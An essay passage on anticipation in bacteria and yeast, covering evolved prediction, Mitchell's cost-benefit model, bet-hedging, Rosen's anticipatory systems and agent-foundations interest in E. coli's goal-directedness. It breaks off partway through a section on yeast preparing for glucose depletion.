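# Anticipation in simple organisms and where goal-directedness starts

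## The question, and the biology it needs

In biology, anticipation is a response to a present signal that prepares an organism for a later condition, and that persists because the condition usually follows. A familiar example is a dog that salivates before its food arrives. Biologists have also reported anticipation in bacteria and yeast, where they often call it "adaptive prediction". In *Biological Prescience*, a review of this work, Deans (2021) argues that such responses are old, widespread and possible without a brain. It is less clear how much information about the world they require, and whether it makes sense to say that a microbe has goals.

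A central case is *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the mammalian gut. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, its surroundings warm at once from below 30 °C to 37 °C. Oxygen runs out later, as the bacterium travels down to the intestine. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) warmed cultures from 25 to 37 °C while oxygen was still plentiful, and the cells turned down their genes for using oxygen anyway. This response looks sensible if warmth usually means that oxygen is about to run out, even though respiration with oxygen is the cell's best source of energy.

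One could describe the bacterium as predicting the loss of oxygen, carrying a model of its route into the gut, or even pursuing survival there. A much plainer description is that warming turns down certain genes, and ancestors with this response left more descendants. Choosing between these descriptions requires some biology first.

### How a cell switches genes on and off

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a protein, and proteins carry out most of the tasks in a cell, from digesting sugar to copying DNA. To make a protein, an enzyme called RNA polymerase first copies the gene into messenger RNA, a step called transcription. Ribosomes then read this RNA and assemble the protein, a step called translation. The polymerase starts at a promoter, a short stretch of DNA just ahead of the gene. In bacteria, one promoter often serves a group of neighbouring genes, called an operon, which the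 cell transcribes as a unit.

Transcription factors are proteins that control how often this happens. They bind DNA near a promoter and either help or hinder the polymerase. Many bind only under certain chemical conditions, which is how a change outside the cell alters which proteins the cell makes.

*Agent-Based Modeling of Oxygen-Responsive Transcription Factors in Escherichia coli* (Bai, Rolfe and colleagues, 2014) simulates, molecule by molecule, the two *E. coli* transcription factors that respond to oxygen, FNR and ArcA. FNR contains a cluster of iron and sulfur atoms. Without oxygen the cluster is stable, and FNR molecules pair up and bind DNA. When oxygen reacts with the cluster, the pairs split into single molecules, which cannot bind. ArcA responds to oxygen indirectly, through its partner ArcB, which sits in the cell membrane and reacts to the state of the respiratory machinery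 there. When oxygen runs short, ArcB passes a phosphate group to ArcA, which can then bind DNA.

In *The Bacterial Response Regulator ArcA Uses a Diverse Binding Site Architecture*, Park, Akhtar and colleagues (2013) mapped 176 places where ArcA binds the genome in cells growing without oxygen. By comparing normal cells with cells that lacked the gene for ArcA, they found that it directly controls 85 operons. It represses 74 of them, including operons for the enzymes that break down food when oxygen is available.

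ArcA also regulates the operons for two enzymes, Cyo and Cyd, that pass electrons to oxygen at the end of respiration. Cyo yields more energy than Cyd but needs plenty of oxygen, while Cyd works when oxygen is scarce. As the oxygen supply falls, ArcA represses the Cyo operon and activates the Cyd operon. In the counts that Bai and colleagues used, a cell has about 10,000 Cyd molecules in oxygen-saturated medium and about 67,000 when the supply falls a little short of what fully aerobic growth needs.

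Biologists would call this direct regulation, because the response to low oxygen begins once oxygen is low. In the warming experiment, expression of the Cyo genes also fell and expression of the Cyd genes rose, but oxygen was still present.

### Why an early start can pay

Protein synthesis takes up to two thirds of a cell's energy supply, by one estimate cited in *Translational demand is not a major source of plasmid-associated fitness costs*. In *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, Price, Wetmore and colleagues (2016) estimate that a useless but harmless protein slows growth by about one to two times its share of all the protein in the cell. If 1% of a cell's protein is useless, then, the cell grows 1 to 2% more slowly. That is a serious disadvantage for a bacterium, because bacterial populations are so large that an advantage of one part in a million should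 be enough to win out over evolutionary time.

Even so, *E. coli* carries a lot of protein it is not using. Price and colleagues grew about 150,000 mutants on glucose, each with a random DNA insertion, to see which genes mattered there. Genes with no measurable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production. Allowing for genes that back each other up reduced this to 22%, and more than half of that came from genes that matter under other conditions. The team concluded that at least 13% of the cell's protein is "on standby". Standby protein prepares a cell for change without any cue, but the cell spends resources on it all the time. With a reliable cue, the cell can make the protein only when the change is likely.

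Cells are also slow to change their stock of proteins, though the individual steps are fast. BioNumbers' *Transcription and translation rates* gives about 45 DNA bases a second for transcription in *E. coli* and about 15 amino acids a second for translation. At those rates, transcribing the 900 coding bases for a 300-amino-acid protein takes about 20 seconds, and so does translating them. *Reprogramming of Escherichia coli K-12 Metabolism during the Initial Phase of Transition* reports that messenger RNAs for oxygen-based metabolism rose within five minutes when researchers exposed oxygen-free cultures to air.

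The delay comes from the sheer number of copies that a cell needs, and from the old proteins, which linger. Most bacterial proteins are stable, so their concentration falls mainly because the cell grows and divides. A simple model, of the kind that Namboothiri, Pandey and Hu (2026), in *Resolving emergent transient oscillations in gene circuits with a growth-coupled model*, take as their starting point, makes the delay exact. Let P be the amount of a protein, k its rate of production and d the rate at which it disappears:

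dP/dt = k − d·P

If production switches on at time zero and k stays constant, P reaches half its final level after

t½ = ln 2 / d

For a stable protein, d is the rate of dilution by growth, or ln 2 divided by the population's doubling time. The response time, ln 2/d, therefore equals one doubling time, which is 20 to 40 minutes for fast-growing *E. coli*. When production stops, the protein's concentration halves with each doubling.

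A cell that starts changing its proteins only when the oxygen falls will therefore have the wrong ones for at least that long, and for longer if the lack of oxygen slows its growth. Tagkopoulos and colleagues illustrate the value of a warning with a temperature rise about 20 minutes before the oxygen falls. That is about one doubling time, enough for the cell to get roughly halfway through the change.

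Responding late to a change harms some bacteria far more than others. *Low Probability of Initiating nirS Transcription Explains Observed Gas Kinetics and Growth* describes experiments on four species that can respire with nitrogen compounds when oxygen is gone. After experimenters flushed the oxygen out, three of the four grew little or not at all for 4 to 30 hours. *E. coli* can fall back on fermentation, so a late response probably harms it less.

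Starting early is also risky, because the expected change doesn't always follow the cue. A bacterium that warms up in a sunlit puddle and turns down its respiration genes gives up energy for nothing. Whether the response benefits the bacterium overall depends on how often warmth means it is entering the gut, how much a prepared cell gains there, and how much a cell loses by responding to warmth elsewhere.

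### Fitness, selection and learning

Biologists measure that balance as fitness, which means reproductive success. For microbes the most direct method is a race. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, mixed two strains in one flask, counted both, let them compete for 24 hours and counted them again. The fitness of strain A relative to strain B is

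w = ln(A_final / A_initial) / ln(B_final / B_initial)

Relative fitness, w, is the number of times strain A doubles divided by the number of times strain B doubles. If A doubles seven times while B doubles six times, w is 7/6, or about 1.17, and A will take over the flask if the two keep competing.

Natural selection is this race over many generations. Copying errors produce random differences in DNA. Suppose one error links warming to the oxygen genes in a population that often passes through the gut. Cells with the link leave more descendants, so the link spreads. This happens without any cell learning that warmth comes before the loss of oxygen. The only feedback in evolution is differential birth and death, according to *Evolving autonomous learning in cognitive networks*.

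Learning happens within one lifetime. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) defines it as neuroscience and psychology usually do, as a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Some behaviour that looks learned is inherited. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Inheritance and learning often work together. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

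The vocabulary in this field can mislead. Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe the link between temperature and oxygen in *E. coli* as "associative learning", a phrase psychologists use for what a dog does when it connects a bell with food. Their evidence was that the link weakened over generations of laboratory evolution, so the population changed rather than individual cells. "Evolved prediction" is a better name for a link that selection built and that stays nearly fixed throughout an individual's life. Zador notes that AI researchers use "learning" in another sense, to mean extracting statistical regularities from data into the parameters of a network, whether or not an animal's experience or behaviour is involved.

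### Feedback, and two kinds of prediction

The usual contrast to anticipation is homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal state such as body temperature. It normally works by negative feedback, as a household thermostat does. The owner chooses a set point, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the gap between the reading and the set point is the error. When the room is too cold, the thermostat turns on the heater, then turns it off once the error has shrunk. The feedback is "negative" because the response opposes the deviation that triggered it. Deans classes this kind of homeostasis as reactive because it begins only after an error exists.

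A better heating system also uses an outdoor thermometer and turns on the boiler when the weather gets colder, before the room has cooled. Engineers call this feedforward control. The drop in outdoor temperature is a cue that the room will cool, much as warmth seems to be a cue to *E. coli* that it will lose oxygen. Few people would credit the boiler with foresight, since an engineer noticed the pattern and built in the link.

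A system can act ahead of time with very little, and how little depends on the kind of prediction involved. Event prediction is information about what will happen next, whatever the system does. For example, someone about to leave for work sees dark clouds and expects rain at nine. Action-conditional prediction is information about what would happen next under each available action. The same person may work out that walking means arriving wet and that taking the bus means arriving dry but late. In symbols, event prediction is P(next state | present signs), and action-conditional prediction is P(next state | present signs, action).

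A commuter with action-conditional predictions can change plans when priorities change. If being on time becomes more important than staying dry, the commuter can use the same predictions to choose walking. A commuter with only a rain forecast also needs a rule for what to do, such as "take an umbrella when the clouds are dark", and the forecast does not supply that rule.

If the ecological explanation is right, selection gave *E. coli* its rule of turning down respiration genes on warming. Oxygen disappears further down the gut whether or not a given cell has turned down these genes, so warmth carries information about an event. The cell can respond well without information about what would happen if it responded differently. Some lineages turned the genes down on warming and others did not, and they left different numbers of descendants, so the responses were compared between lineages.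 This explanation does not require a world model in the strict sense, an internal structure that supports action-conditional prediction. Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe "internal representations" in networks that they evolved on a computer, but those networks captured the timing of signals and food, which is event prediction.

### Why researchers on agency care about a bacterium

People who study the foundations of agency, mostly with future AI systems in mind, are also interested in these cases. They want a mathematical account of what it is for a physical system to have beliefs and pursue goals. The standard theory gives an agent a probabilistic model of the world and a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for the agent. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected score. The theory usually leaves the agent outside its environment, like a player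 at a computer game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world. The agent's model has to fit inside the environment it models, and the agent is made of physical parts that can work against each other. A bacterium is in this position too, and its mechanisms are far easier to study than a person's.

The researcher John Wentworth proposed studying real systems that behave somewhat like agents, such as bacteria, neural networks and financial markets, by applying the standard theory to one of them, seeing where it fails, and repairing it. He had tried this on markets. In general a market has no utility function, although the standard theorems suggest that something so hard to exploit should have one, and Wentworth found that a committee of several agents described it better. He suggested that characterizing the "wants and ontology" of *E. coli* (its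 ontology being the categories in which it models the world) would be a natural stepping stone toward eventually doing the same for humans, which he saw as the core of aligning AI with what people want. He granted that bacteria do not reflect or plan changes to themselves, but answered that physics needed Newton's theory of gravity before it could get to Einstein's.

A commenter doubted that there was one right answer. On this view, people ascribe wants and beliefs to *E. coli* because it is a convenient way to think about something complicated, and several ascriptions may each have advantages without any being clearly best. The commenter argued that predictive success will not single one out, even for humans, because a model of a person together with their phone also predicts well.

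Wentworth replied that some systems implement a particular probabilistic model and others do not, and that this is a mathematical fact that still holds under approximation. He also expected few rival descriptions to be self-contained, and gave the equations of fluid flow as an example. They track average density and momentum in each small region, and those quantities are enough to predict one another without tracking single molecules. If a quantity is added or dropped, the description is no longer self-contained.

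That reply depends on the word "approximation". A reader of a related essay, *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, objected that what a single neuron does is not even approximately Bayesian reasoning, and the same objection could be made about a bacterium's gene circuit. Wentworth kept working on the problem, and *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a long AXRP interview about his research, includes agency in *E. coli* among its topics. For the warming response, his position needs a test that could distinguish a cell that models the coming loss of oxygen from a cell in which heat merely turns some genes down. If nobody can describe such a test, the commenter has the stronger argument, at least for this bacterium.

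## What counts as anticipation

Biologists usually call a response anticipatory if it prepares the organism for a later condition and persists because that condition usually follows the trigger. The trigger can be a phase of an internal clock or a cue, meaning any present signal that carries information about the later condition. It is hard to test whether a bacterium models what is coming, but easier to test whether one of its responses meets this definition.

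"Prepares" means that the organism does better when the condition arrives than it would have done without the response. "Persists because" is a claim about natural selection and is much harder to establish. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) describes a microbe that switches on its system for acquiring iron while iron is plentiful. The microbe could be preparing for a place where iron is scarce, or its genes could just be poorly regulated.

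### Five ways to handle two conditions

Mitchell (2009) diagrams the alternative strategies in a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*. An organism meets one condition, S1, and later another, S2, and has a suitable response to each, R1 and R2. The strategies differ in which condition triggers which response.

| Strategy | S1 triggers | S2 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | R1 | R2 |
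| Overlapping response | R1, which shares some genes with R2 | R2, which shares some genes with R1 |
| Stochastic switching | R1 or R2, at random | R1 or R2, at random |
| Symmetric association | R1 and R2 | R1 and R2 |
| Anticipation | R1 and R2 | R2 only |

In yeast, heat, salt and other stresses each activate their own genes, along with a shared set that helps protect against all of them. Stochastic switching is a form of bet-hedging in which genetically identical cells vary at random, so some are ready for a change without having predicted it.

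Anticipation differs from symmetric association only in that S2 does not trigger the response to S1. If S1 reliably comes first, it predicts S2, but S2 does not predict S1, so a response shaped by the order of events should run only from S1 to S2. Mitchell calls this one-way strategy "adaptive conditioning", after Pavlov's experiments on dogs. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues published the idea in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* as "adaptive prediction", the name biologists now use.

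The warming response of *E. coli* doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Mitchell classes it as symmetric because a fall in oxygen also affects the genes for coping with heat, even though warmth comes first in the gut. The cells may have one programme for "being in the gut" that either warmth or low oxygen can set off. This symmetry removes one reason to believe that the response is anticipatory, but it doesn't rule anticipation out, since the response to warming could still persist because oxygen loss follows, whatever the reverse link is for.

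### Three tests

Mitchell proposes three tests for whether a response like this is an adaptation to the order of events.

If cells use S1 to anticipate S2, exposure to S1 should help them cope with S2, but not the reverse. To test this, an experimenter exposes cells to S1 and then S2, compares their growth or survival with that of cells exposed to S2 alone, and repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the cells instead have a general stress response, a mild dose of either stress should protect them against the other. A benefit only in the natural order is evidence against overlapping responses and symmetric association. It isn't decisive, because the response to S1 might be broader and include most of what S2 requires.

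The preparation should also be specific to the cue. Cells that are well fed or have activated a general stress response might cope better with S2 whatever came before it. To rule this out, the experimenter replaces S1 with similar conditions that don't precede S2 in the organism's natural habitat. If the cue is a sugar, for example, chemically similar sugars should prepare the cells less well for S2.

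Finally, making R2 should reduce fitness during S1 and bring no benefit until S2 arrives. Without this test, apparent preparation could be a direct response to S1. For example, genes labelled "oxidative stress genes" might switch on in the heat because they help against heat. The test also excludes accidental crosstalk, in which one genetic circuit unintentionally activates another. Crosstalk is widespread in cells, according to *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, partly because transcription factors also bind DNA sites other than their own. Crosstalk can persist indefinitely if it does no harm, but if it slows growth, it should disappear unless some benefit makes up for it.

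One way to test whether the response reduces fitness when S2 doesn't follow is to grow a population for many generations with S1 but never S2, and see whether the link fades. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* takes the weakening of the link between heat and oxygen in laboratory-evolved *E. coli* as a sign that the unneeded response was "neutral or costly". Mutations can break the link even if the response is neutral, though in a large population the broken version should then take far longer to spread than if the response were harmful. Measuring growth with and without the response is a more direct test.

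A response that passes all three tests is probably an adaptation to S1 coming before S2. But the tests take place in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides whether S2 follows S1, so they don't measure how often it does in the wild. Whether the response benefits the organism depends heavily on that frequency.

### When preparing pays

Consider two strains that differ in one respect. The first makes R2 as soon as S1 appears, while the second waits for S2. Let p be the chance that S2 follows S1. When it does, the early strain gains a benefit B from being ready and pays a cost C for having started early. When S2 doesn't follow, the early strain has responded to a false alarm. It pays a cost C′ and gains nothing. If S2 arrives without S1, both strains respond at the same moment and neither has an advantage. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives Mitchell's basic equation:

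fitness difference = p(B − C) − (1 − p)C′

If B is larger than C, preparing pays whenever this is above zero, which means

p > C′ / (B − C + C′)

Suppose being ready adds B = 0.10 to the natural logarithm of the population's size, which is roughly 10% more cells. Starting early lowers the logarithm by 0.02 when S2 follows, and a false alarm lowers it by 0.04. The break-even value of p, the probability that S2 follows S1, is then 0.04 / (0.10 − 0.02 + 0.04), or one third. At p = 0.5 the early strain gains an average of 0.02 per encounter with S1, and at p = 0.2 it loses an average of 0.016. If B were 0.20, preparing would be beneficial on average at any p above about 0.18.

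A cue can therefore be worth acting on even if it is wrong most of the time, so "usually follows" in the definition has to mean "follows often enough that acting on the cue does more good than harm on average".

False alarms often cost more than well-timed preparation because they last longer. When S2 does arrive, the waiting strain starts making R2 as well, so the early strain has paid extra only for its head start. In a false alarm it pays for as long as S1 lasts. Mitchell builds this into a fuller model, using the same equation for protein build-up that explains why cells respond slowly. Let T be the time between the start of S1 and the start of S2, T₁ the duration of S1, and d the rate at which growth dilutes the protein. Let g be the growth rate that a full supply of the protein adds during S2, and c the growth rate lost while making it. If S2 lasts long enough for the slower strain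 to catch up, then

B = g(1 − e^(−dT)) / d, C = cT, C′ = cT₁

The benefit levels off as the protein approaches its full level, but the cost keeps rising with time. There is therefore a best head start, at which one more minute of preparation costs as much as it brings:

T = ln(g/c) / d

If g is four times c, this is two doubling times. A cell that gets its cue earlier than that would do better to wait.

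### Partial preparation and a check of the model

A cell can prepare partially, with S1 switching R2 on partway and S2 then switching it on fully. *E. coli* does something like this when lactose partly switches on its genes for using maltose, a sugar it meets further along the gut.

Partial preparation can be the best strategy because the burden of making a protein rises faster than the amount made. In the curve that Mitchell uses, which comes from earlier measurements on *E. coli*, producing at half the full rate imposes about 31% of the burden of producing at the full rate. In the model, half the preparation brings half the benefit. In the example above, a cue with p = 0.3 is slightly too unreliable for full preparation, which loses 0.004 per encounter. Half preparation gains about 0.004 and remains beneficial until p falls to about 0.22. If the burden rose in proportion to production,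 partial preparation would never beat both full preparation and no preparation.

Mitchell tested part of the model on the lactose operon, the genes that *E. coli* uses to import and digest lactose. An artificial inducer, IPTG, switches these genes on without feeding the cells. Mitchell gave IPTG to some cultures growing on glycerol, a poorer food, up to 30 minutes before adding lactose. Control cultures received both at once. Mitchell compared the population sizes two and a half hours after adding the lactose.

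The predictions came from separately measured costs and benefits, with no adjustable parameters. They also had to include a cost specific to lactose, because cells that already have many lactose importers take up the sugar so fast that they lose some of their membrane voltage. Mitchell estimated this cost from a mutant that can import lactose but can't digest it. With this cost included, the predictions fitted the measurements well, although the effects were only a few per cent.

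This is good evidence that B and C behave as the model assumes, at least for one operon. But lactose always followed the inducer, so the experiment did not test unreliable cues. And because the experimenter supplied the link between cue and response, the experiment could not show that natural selection would produce one.

Mitchell also tried to produce an anticipatory link through selection. For 113 daily cycles, Mitchell exposed some *E. coli* cultures to maltose followed by heat shock, and others to maltose followed by lactose. The assays detected no such link in either group. All of the evolved lineages grew faster on glycerol, and those exposed to heat became more resistant to it. Mitchell suspects that these simpler improvements were more beneficial and spread first. The equation gives the conditions under which selection would favour an anticipatory link once it exists, but not the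 odds that the right mutations occur.

### Bet-hedging

Some populations prepare for a change without any cue. The standard example is persister cells, which have stopped growing. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that they make up about one in a million cells in a fast-growing population of *E. coli*. Many antibiotics kill growing cells much more readily than dormant ones, so persisters can survive a treatment and start the population again. They are not resistant mutants, since a population grown from a single persister contains the same small fraction of persisters as the original.

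Bet-hedging lowers a population's average success to make it steadier. *Adaptive noise* defines it as giving up some arithmetic mean fitness to raise the geometric mean over many generations. The geometric mean determines long-run growth because growth multiplies from one period to the next. For example, if good and bad periods are equally common, growing cells might multiply fourfold in a good period and fall to a tenth of their number in a bad one, while the number of dormant cells stays the same in both. A population in which every cell is growing has an arithmetic mean of 2.05 per period, but its geometric mean is √(4 × 0.1), or 0.63, so it dies out. If half the cells are dormant at the start of each period, the population grows by a factor of 2.5 in good periods and falls to 0.55 of its size in bad ones. Its arithmetic mean is only about 1.5, but its geometric mean is 1.17, so it grows.

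A population that could sense which kind of period was coming would do even better. If all its cells grew in good periods and lay dormant in bad ones, its geometric mean growth would be 2, minus whatever growth it lost to sensing.

Sensing works better than bet-hedging when good information is available in time and takes few enough resources to obtain. *Evolutionary dynamics of competing phenotype-structured populations in periodically fluctuating environments* gives the usual rule that sensing suits regular changes that leave time to react, while bet-hedging suits irregular ones. In a theory Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler published in 2005, random switching can also beat sensing when the environment changes rarely. Every sensing cell has to maintain its sensors, even through long periods without change. A population that switches at random has the disadvantage that some of its cells are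 always in the wrong state, but it needs very few of these cells if change is rare.

Kussell and Leibler also found that the best switching rates mirror the statistics of the environment. If one state of the environment lasts a thousand generations on average, cells should leave the matching state about once per thousand generations. The switching rates of a well-adapted bet-hedging population therefore reflect how often changes come, but not when the next one will. Bet-hedging falls outside the definition of anticipation because an anticipating cell responds differently when the cue is present, whereas the proportion of persisters here is the same whether or not an antibiotic is coming.

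Anticipation and bet-hedging can be hard to tell apart in practice. Cells vary for many reasons, and *Adaptive noise* warns that microbiologists often infer bet-hedging from variation alone. A population can also combine the two strategies. *Shifting Sugars and Shifting Paradigms* treats them as opposite ends of a spectrum and suggests that some bet-hedging is worthwhile when anticipation is possible but inaccurate. For instance, a cue could prompt half the cells to prepare fully while the rest do nothing. A measurement averaged over the whole culture could not distinguish this from every cell preparing halfway. Mitchell points out that his own data have this limitation, and that measuring cells one at a time would show which is happening.

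### Rosen's stronger definition

Nothing so far requires the organism to contain a model. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that a model was the whole point. Rosen (2012), in *Anticipatory Systems*, a book first published in 1985, starts from a puzzle. Strictly speaking, an anticipatory system is one whose present change depends on the future, and science doesn't allow causes to run backwards. Rosen's solution was that the system contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and acts now on what the model predicts. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, gives the usual formula, which in slightly different symbols is

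x(t + 1) = F(x(t), x̂(t + 1))

Here x(t) is the system's present state and x̂(t + 1) is its present prediction of its next state. The prediction exists at time t, so causes still precede their effects.

Chrisley adds that the prediction must play a causal role. Finding it convenient to describe a stone with this equation doesn't make the stone anticipatory. He also quotes an earlier paper in which Rosen insists that the prediction, rather than the incoming data, is "the actual stimulus". That is a demanding condition for *E. coli*, where the incoming data are the warmth and the response is a change in gene activity. Something in between would have to count as a prediction of low oxygen, and a chain of molecules leading from heat to genes doesn't obviously contain one.

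Rosen held that much, if not most, biological behaviour is model-based, from molecules upwards, and that the model need not be a good one. He could hold this because he used "model" very broadly. According to *A Tale of Two Principles*, one system models another in Rosen's sense if the two behave equivalently with respect to some chosen set of measurable quantities.

A small example comes from *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996). Three enzymes convert substance A0 to A1, A1 to A2, and A2 to A3. The environment sets the level of A0, and A0 also adjusts the third enzyme so that A2 stays constant. Since A2 forms at a rate k₂A1 and disappears at a rate k₃A2, holding it at a level s requires

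k₃ = k₂A1 / s

The third enzyme must therefore keep pace with A1, although its signal comes from A0. A1 lags behind A0, so the signal has to reproduce that lag. The signalling link then contains a model, in Rosen's sense, of the first part of the pathway. The match between the two processes is real and useful, but it is very far from a world model that supports predictions about alternative actions.

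*Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology* calls the models in such circuits "implicit" and notes that performance can drift if part of the controlled process changes, because there is no explicit model to correct. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, identifies Rosen's model with the organized memory of a system, including its genome. On that reading, any link that natural selection has built into *E. coli* counts as a model. But "model" then no longer distinguishes a cell that predicts low oxygen from a cell in which heat turns some genes down, because the link between heat and those genes is already a model.

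Deans defines anticipatory processes by what they do: they operate now to provide a function the organism is expected to need later. This is close to the cue-based definition. Deans prefers "anticipatory" to "predictive" partly because "anticipatory" suggests purpose, which the cue-based definition neither requires nor rules out.

The cue-based definition covers both evolved and learned links, whatever their mechanism. It would even cover the boiler with an outdoor thermometer, if its owners keep the link because cold weather cools the house. It leaves out persisters, the protein that cells keep in reserve, and the food stored in an acorn, because no cue triggers them. *Fictionalism of Anticipation* does treat the acorn's food as a kind of anticipation. The simulations in *Trusting the hand that feeds* are a borderline case. Microbes that received fresh food on a fixed schedule evolved to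 fit the schedule without any external cue, and sometimes the timing was a property of the population as a whole rather than of its members. Whether this counts as anticipation depends on whether some internal process is keeping time.

The definition also leaves out some human foresight. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired software that would otherwise have misread the new date. No such failure had ever followed such a date, so their response could not have persisted because one regularly followthe other. They worked out what would happen if they did nothing. Rosen's definition covers the programmers on both its broad and strict readings. The broad reading also covers the bacterium, but the strict reading, on which a distinct prediction must cause the response, probably doesn't.

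## Evidence that bacteria and yeast prepare for what comes next

Tagkopoulos and colleagues began their 2008 study with a computer simulation to see whether networks of genes and proteins could evolve to predict anything. Each simulated organism was a network of RNAs and proteins that switched one another on and off. It gained energy by making a response protein while food was present, but the protein took a lot of energy to make. Organisms that gathered enough energy divided, and each new organism replaced the one with the least energy.

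In one especially difficult environment, food arrived shortly after either of two signals appeared alone, but not after both appeared together (an "exclusive or" relation). A successful network had to combine the two signals and then delay its response. No stable solution appeared for more than a thousand rounds of the simulation, and the best one arose only after a gene had duplicated and the copy had evolved separately.

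In the resulting network, each signal made the cell build up a helper protein. The helper switched on production of the response protein but blocked the last step that made it active. When the signal ended, the helper quickly broke down and the block lifted, so active response protein appeared at about the time the food did. If both signals were present, they inactivated each other's helpers and the cell did not respond. The delay was the time the helper took to disappear, and mutations could adjust it by changing how fast the helper broke down.

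So predictors can evolve from gene-like parts, at least when researchers choose the signals and the reward. The team ran the warming experiment to test whether real bacteria contain such predictors.

### Warmth and oxygen in *E. coli*

The team measured gene activity across the *E. coli* genome after warming and after a loss of oxygen. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.39, which means that one accounts statistically for about 15% of the variation in the other. The response to oxygen loss correlated much less with the responses to osmotic stress (0.11) and ultraviolet light (−0.06). A general response to stress is therefore unlikely to explain the similarity, although the data on these other stresses seem to come from earlier studies, and differences in method could have lowered the correlations.

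Another possibility was that the cell's chemistry forces warmth and low oxygen to have similar effects. To test this, the team grew *E. coli* in an environment that reversed the natural pattern, so that oxygen rose about 40 minutes after the temperature rose and fell about 40 minutes after it fell. A cell that turned down respiration on warming would be badly prepared when the oxygen rose.

In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase became more than 50% faster, and the evolved cells had their greatest advantage just after the oxygen rose. Their response to warming also became less correlated with the response to oxygen loss. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation was 0.53 in the parent strain and 0.19 in the evolved strain. At 44 minutes, it was 0.39 and 0.06, respectively.

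Because selection can weaken the link this quickly, it is not a chemical necessity. But the experiment shows only that the link is harmful when the order is reversed, not why *E. coli* had it in the first place. Tagkopoulos and colleagues accept that some unknown feature of its wild habitats, other than the gut, could be responsible. A more direct test would be to warm some cells, then remove the oxygen from both these and unwarmed cells, and see whether the warmed cells grow better.

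Because the association also runs both ways, it can't by itself show that the cells are sensitive to the order of events.

### Lactose before maltose

Mitchell and colleagues looked for links that run only one way. One case involved the sugars lactose and maltose, which *E. coli* encounters in that order in the gut, about three hours apart by the estimate Mitchell used. To see which genes each sugar switched on, he used strains in which the promoter being studied also drives a gene for a fluorescent protein, so brighter cells have a more active promoter.

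Lactose partly switched on the maltose genes, to an average of about 37% of their full response. The rise was statistically significant in four of the five operons. Maltose had no effect on the lactose operon. Direct measurements of messenger RNA showed the same one-way pattern.

Mitchell then tested whether this helps the cells. He grew some cultures on glycerol and others on glycerol with lactose, and after three hours moved equal numbers of cells to maltose. About two hours later, the cultures that had been exposed to lactose were a few per cent larger. They had no such advantage when he reversed the order of the sugars, or when he replaced lactose with galactose or sucrose. He also added a trace of lactose to the control cultures, so that leftover lactose could not explain the difference.

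An advantage of a few per cent at each passage through the gut would be large by evolutionary standards, but the measurement is less secure. Its p-value is 0.02, so if lactose had no effect, about one in fifty such experiments would still show a difference at least this large.

Stronger evidence is that the link weakened when maltose no longer followed lactose. Mitchell examined three lines of *E. coli* that had grown for 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose switched on the maltose genes much less than in the original strain. The cells could still grow on maltose, and maltose itself still switched these genes on. In an evolved strain, exposure to lactose beforehand no longer gave any advantage on maltose.

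The same loss in three separate lines is unlikely to be an accident. Mitchell's explanation is that making maltose proteins when no maltose came slowed the cells down. Alternatively, mutations that improved growth on lactose may have weakened the link as a side effect. His measurements used fresh copies of the original maltose promoters, so the relevant mutations must lie elsewhere in the genome, where they could easily have had other effects.

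### Heat before oxidative stress in yeast

The yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* faces stresses in a regular order when it makes wine. It first ferments the sugar in the grapes, which heats the liquid and adds ethanol. Once the glucose is nearly gone, the cells switch to respiring the ethanol, which produces reactive oxygen compounds that damage them, known as oxidative stress.

Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild dose of one stress and then a severe dose of another. He set the doses so that about half the cells survived the mild stress alone and about 0.5% survived the severe stress alone. He measured protection as

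protection = survival of both in sequence / (survival of mild alone × survival of severe alone)

If the two stresses acted independently, 0.25% of the cells would survive both and the protection would be 1. A protection of 40 would mean that 10% survived.

Mild heat followed by mild ethanol protected yeast 58-fold against severe oxidative stress, and heat alone gave similarly strong protection. For every pair of stresses that yeast meet in the switch between fermentation and respiration, protection was stronger in the natural order than in the reverse. Osmotic stress, which Mitchell applied with a salt, gave almost no protection against oxidative stress (1.06-fold). The 58-fold protection is far larger than the effect of a few per cent that he found in *E. coli*.

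Gene activity followed the same pattern, though less sharply. Heat switched on genes that yeast needs only for oxidative stress, along with those it needs for heat. Oxidative stress had no significant effect on the genes needed only for heat. The difference between the two directions was barely significant (p = 0.043).

To check whether these genes helped yeast withstand heat, Mitchell tested 29 strains that each lacked one of them. About 65% were more sensitive to oxidative stress than normal yeast, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat. The genes therefore seem to do little for the cell during mild heat.

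He did not show that switching them on during heat slows the cells down, and concluded only that doing so is "at least neutral, if not maladaptive". The evidence for a one-way benefit in yeast is therefore strong, but there is no evidence that early activation harms the cells, which would help to rule out harmless crosstalk.

### Yeast before the glucose runs out

The clearest measurements of the advantages and disadvantages of preparing early come from yeast growing on two sugars. Yeast prefers glucose to galactose and normally keeps its galactose genes off while glucose is plentiful. When the glucose runs out, growth often pauses for hours while the cells make the proteins they need to use galactose.

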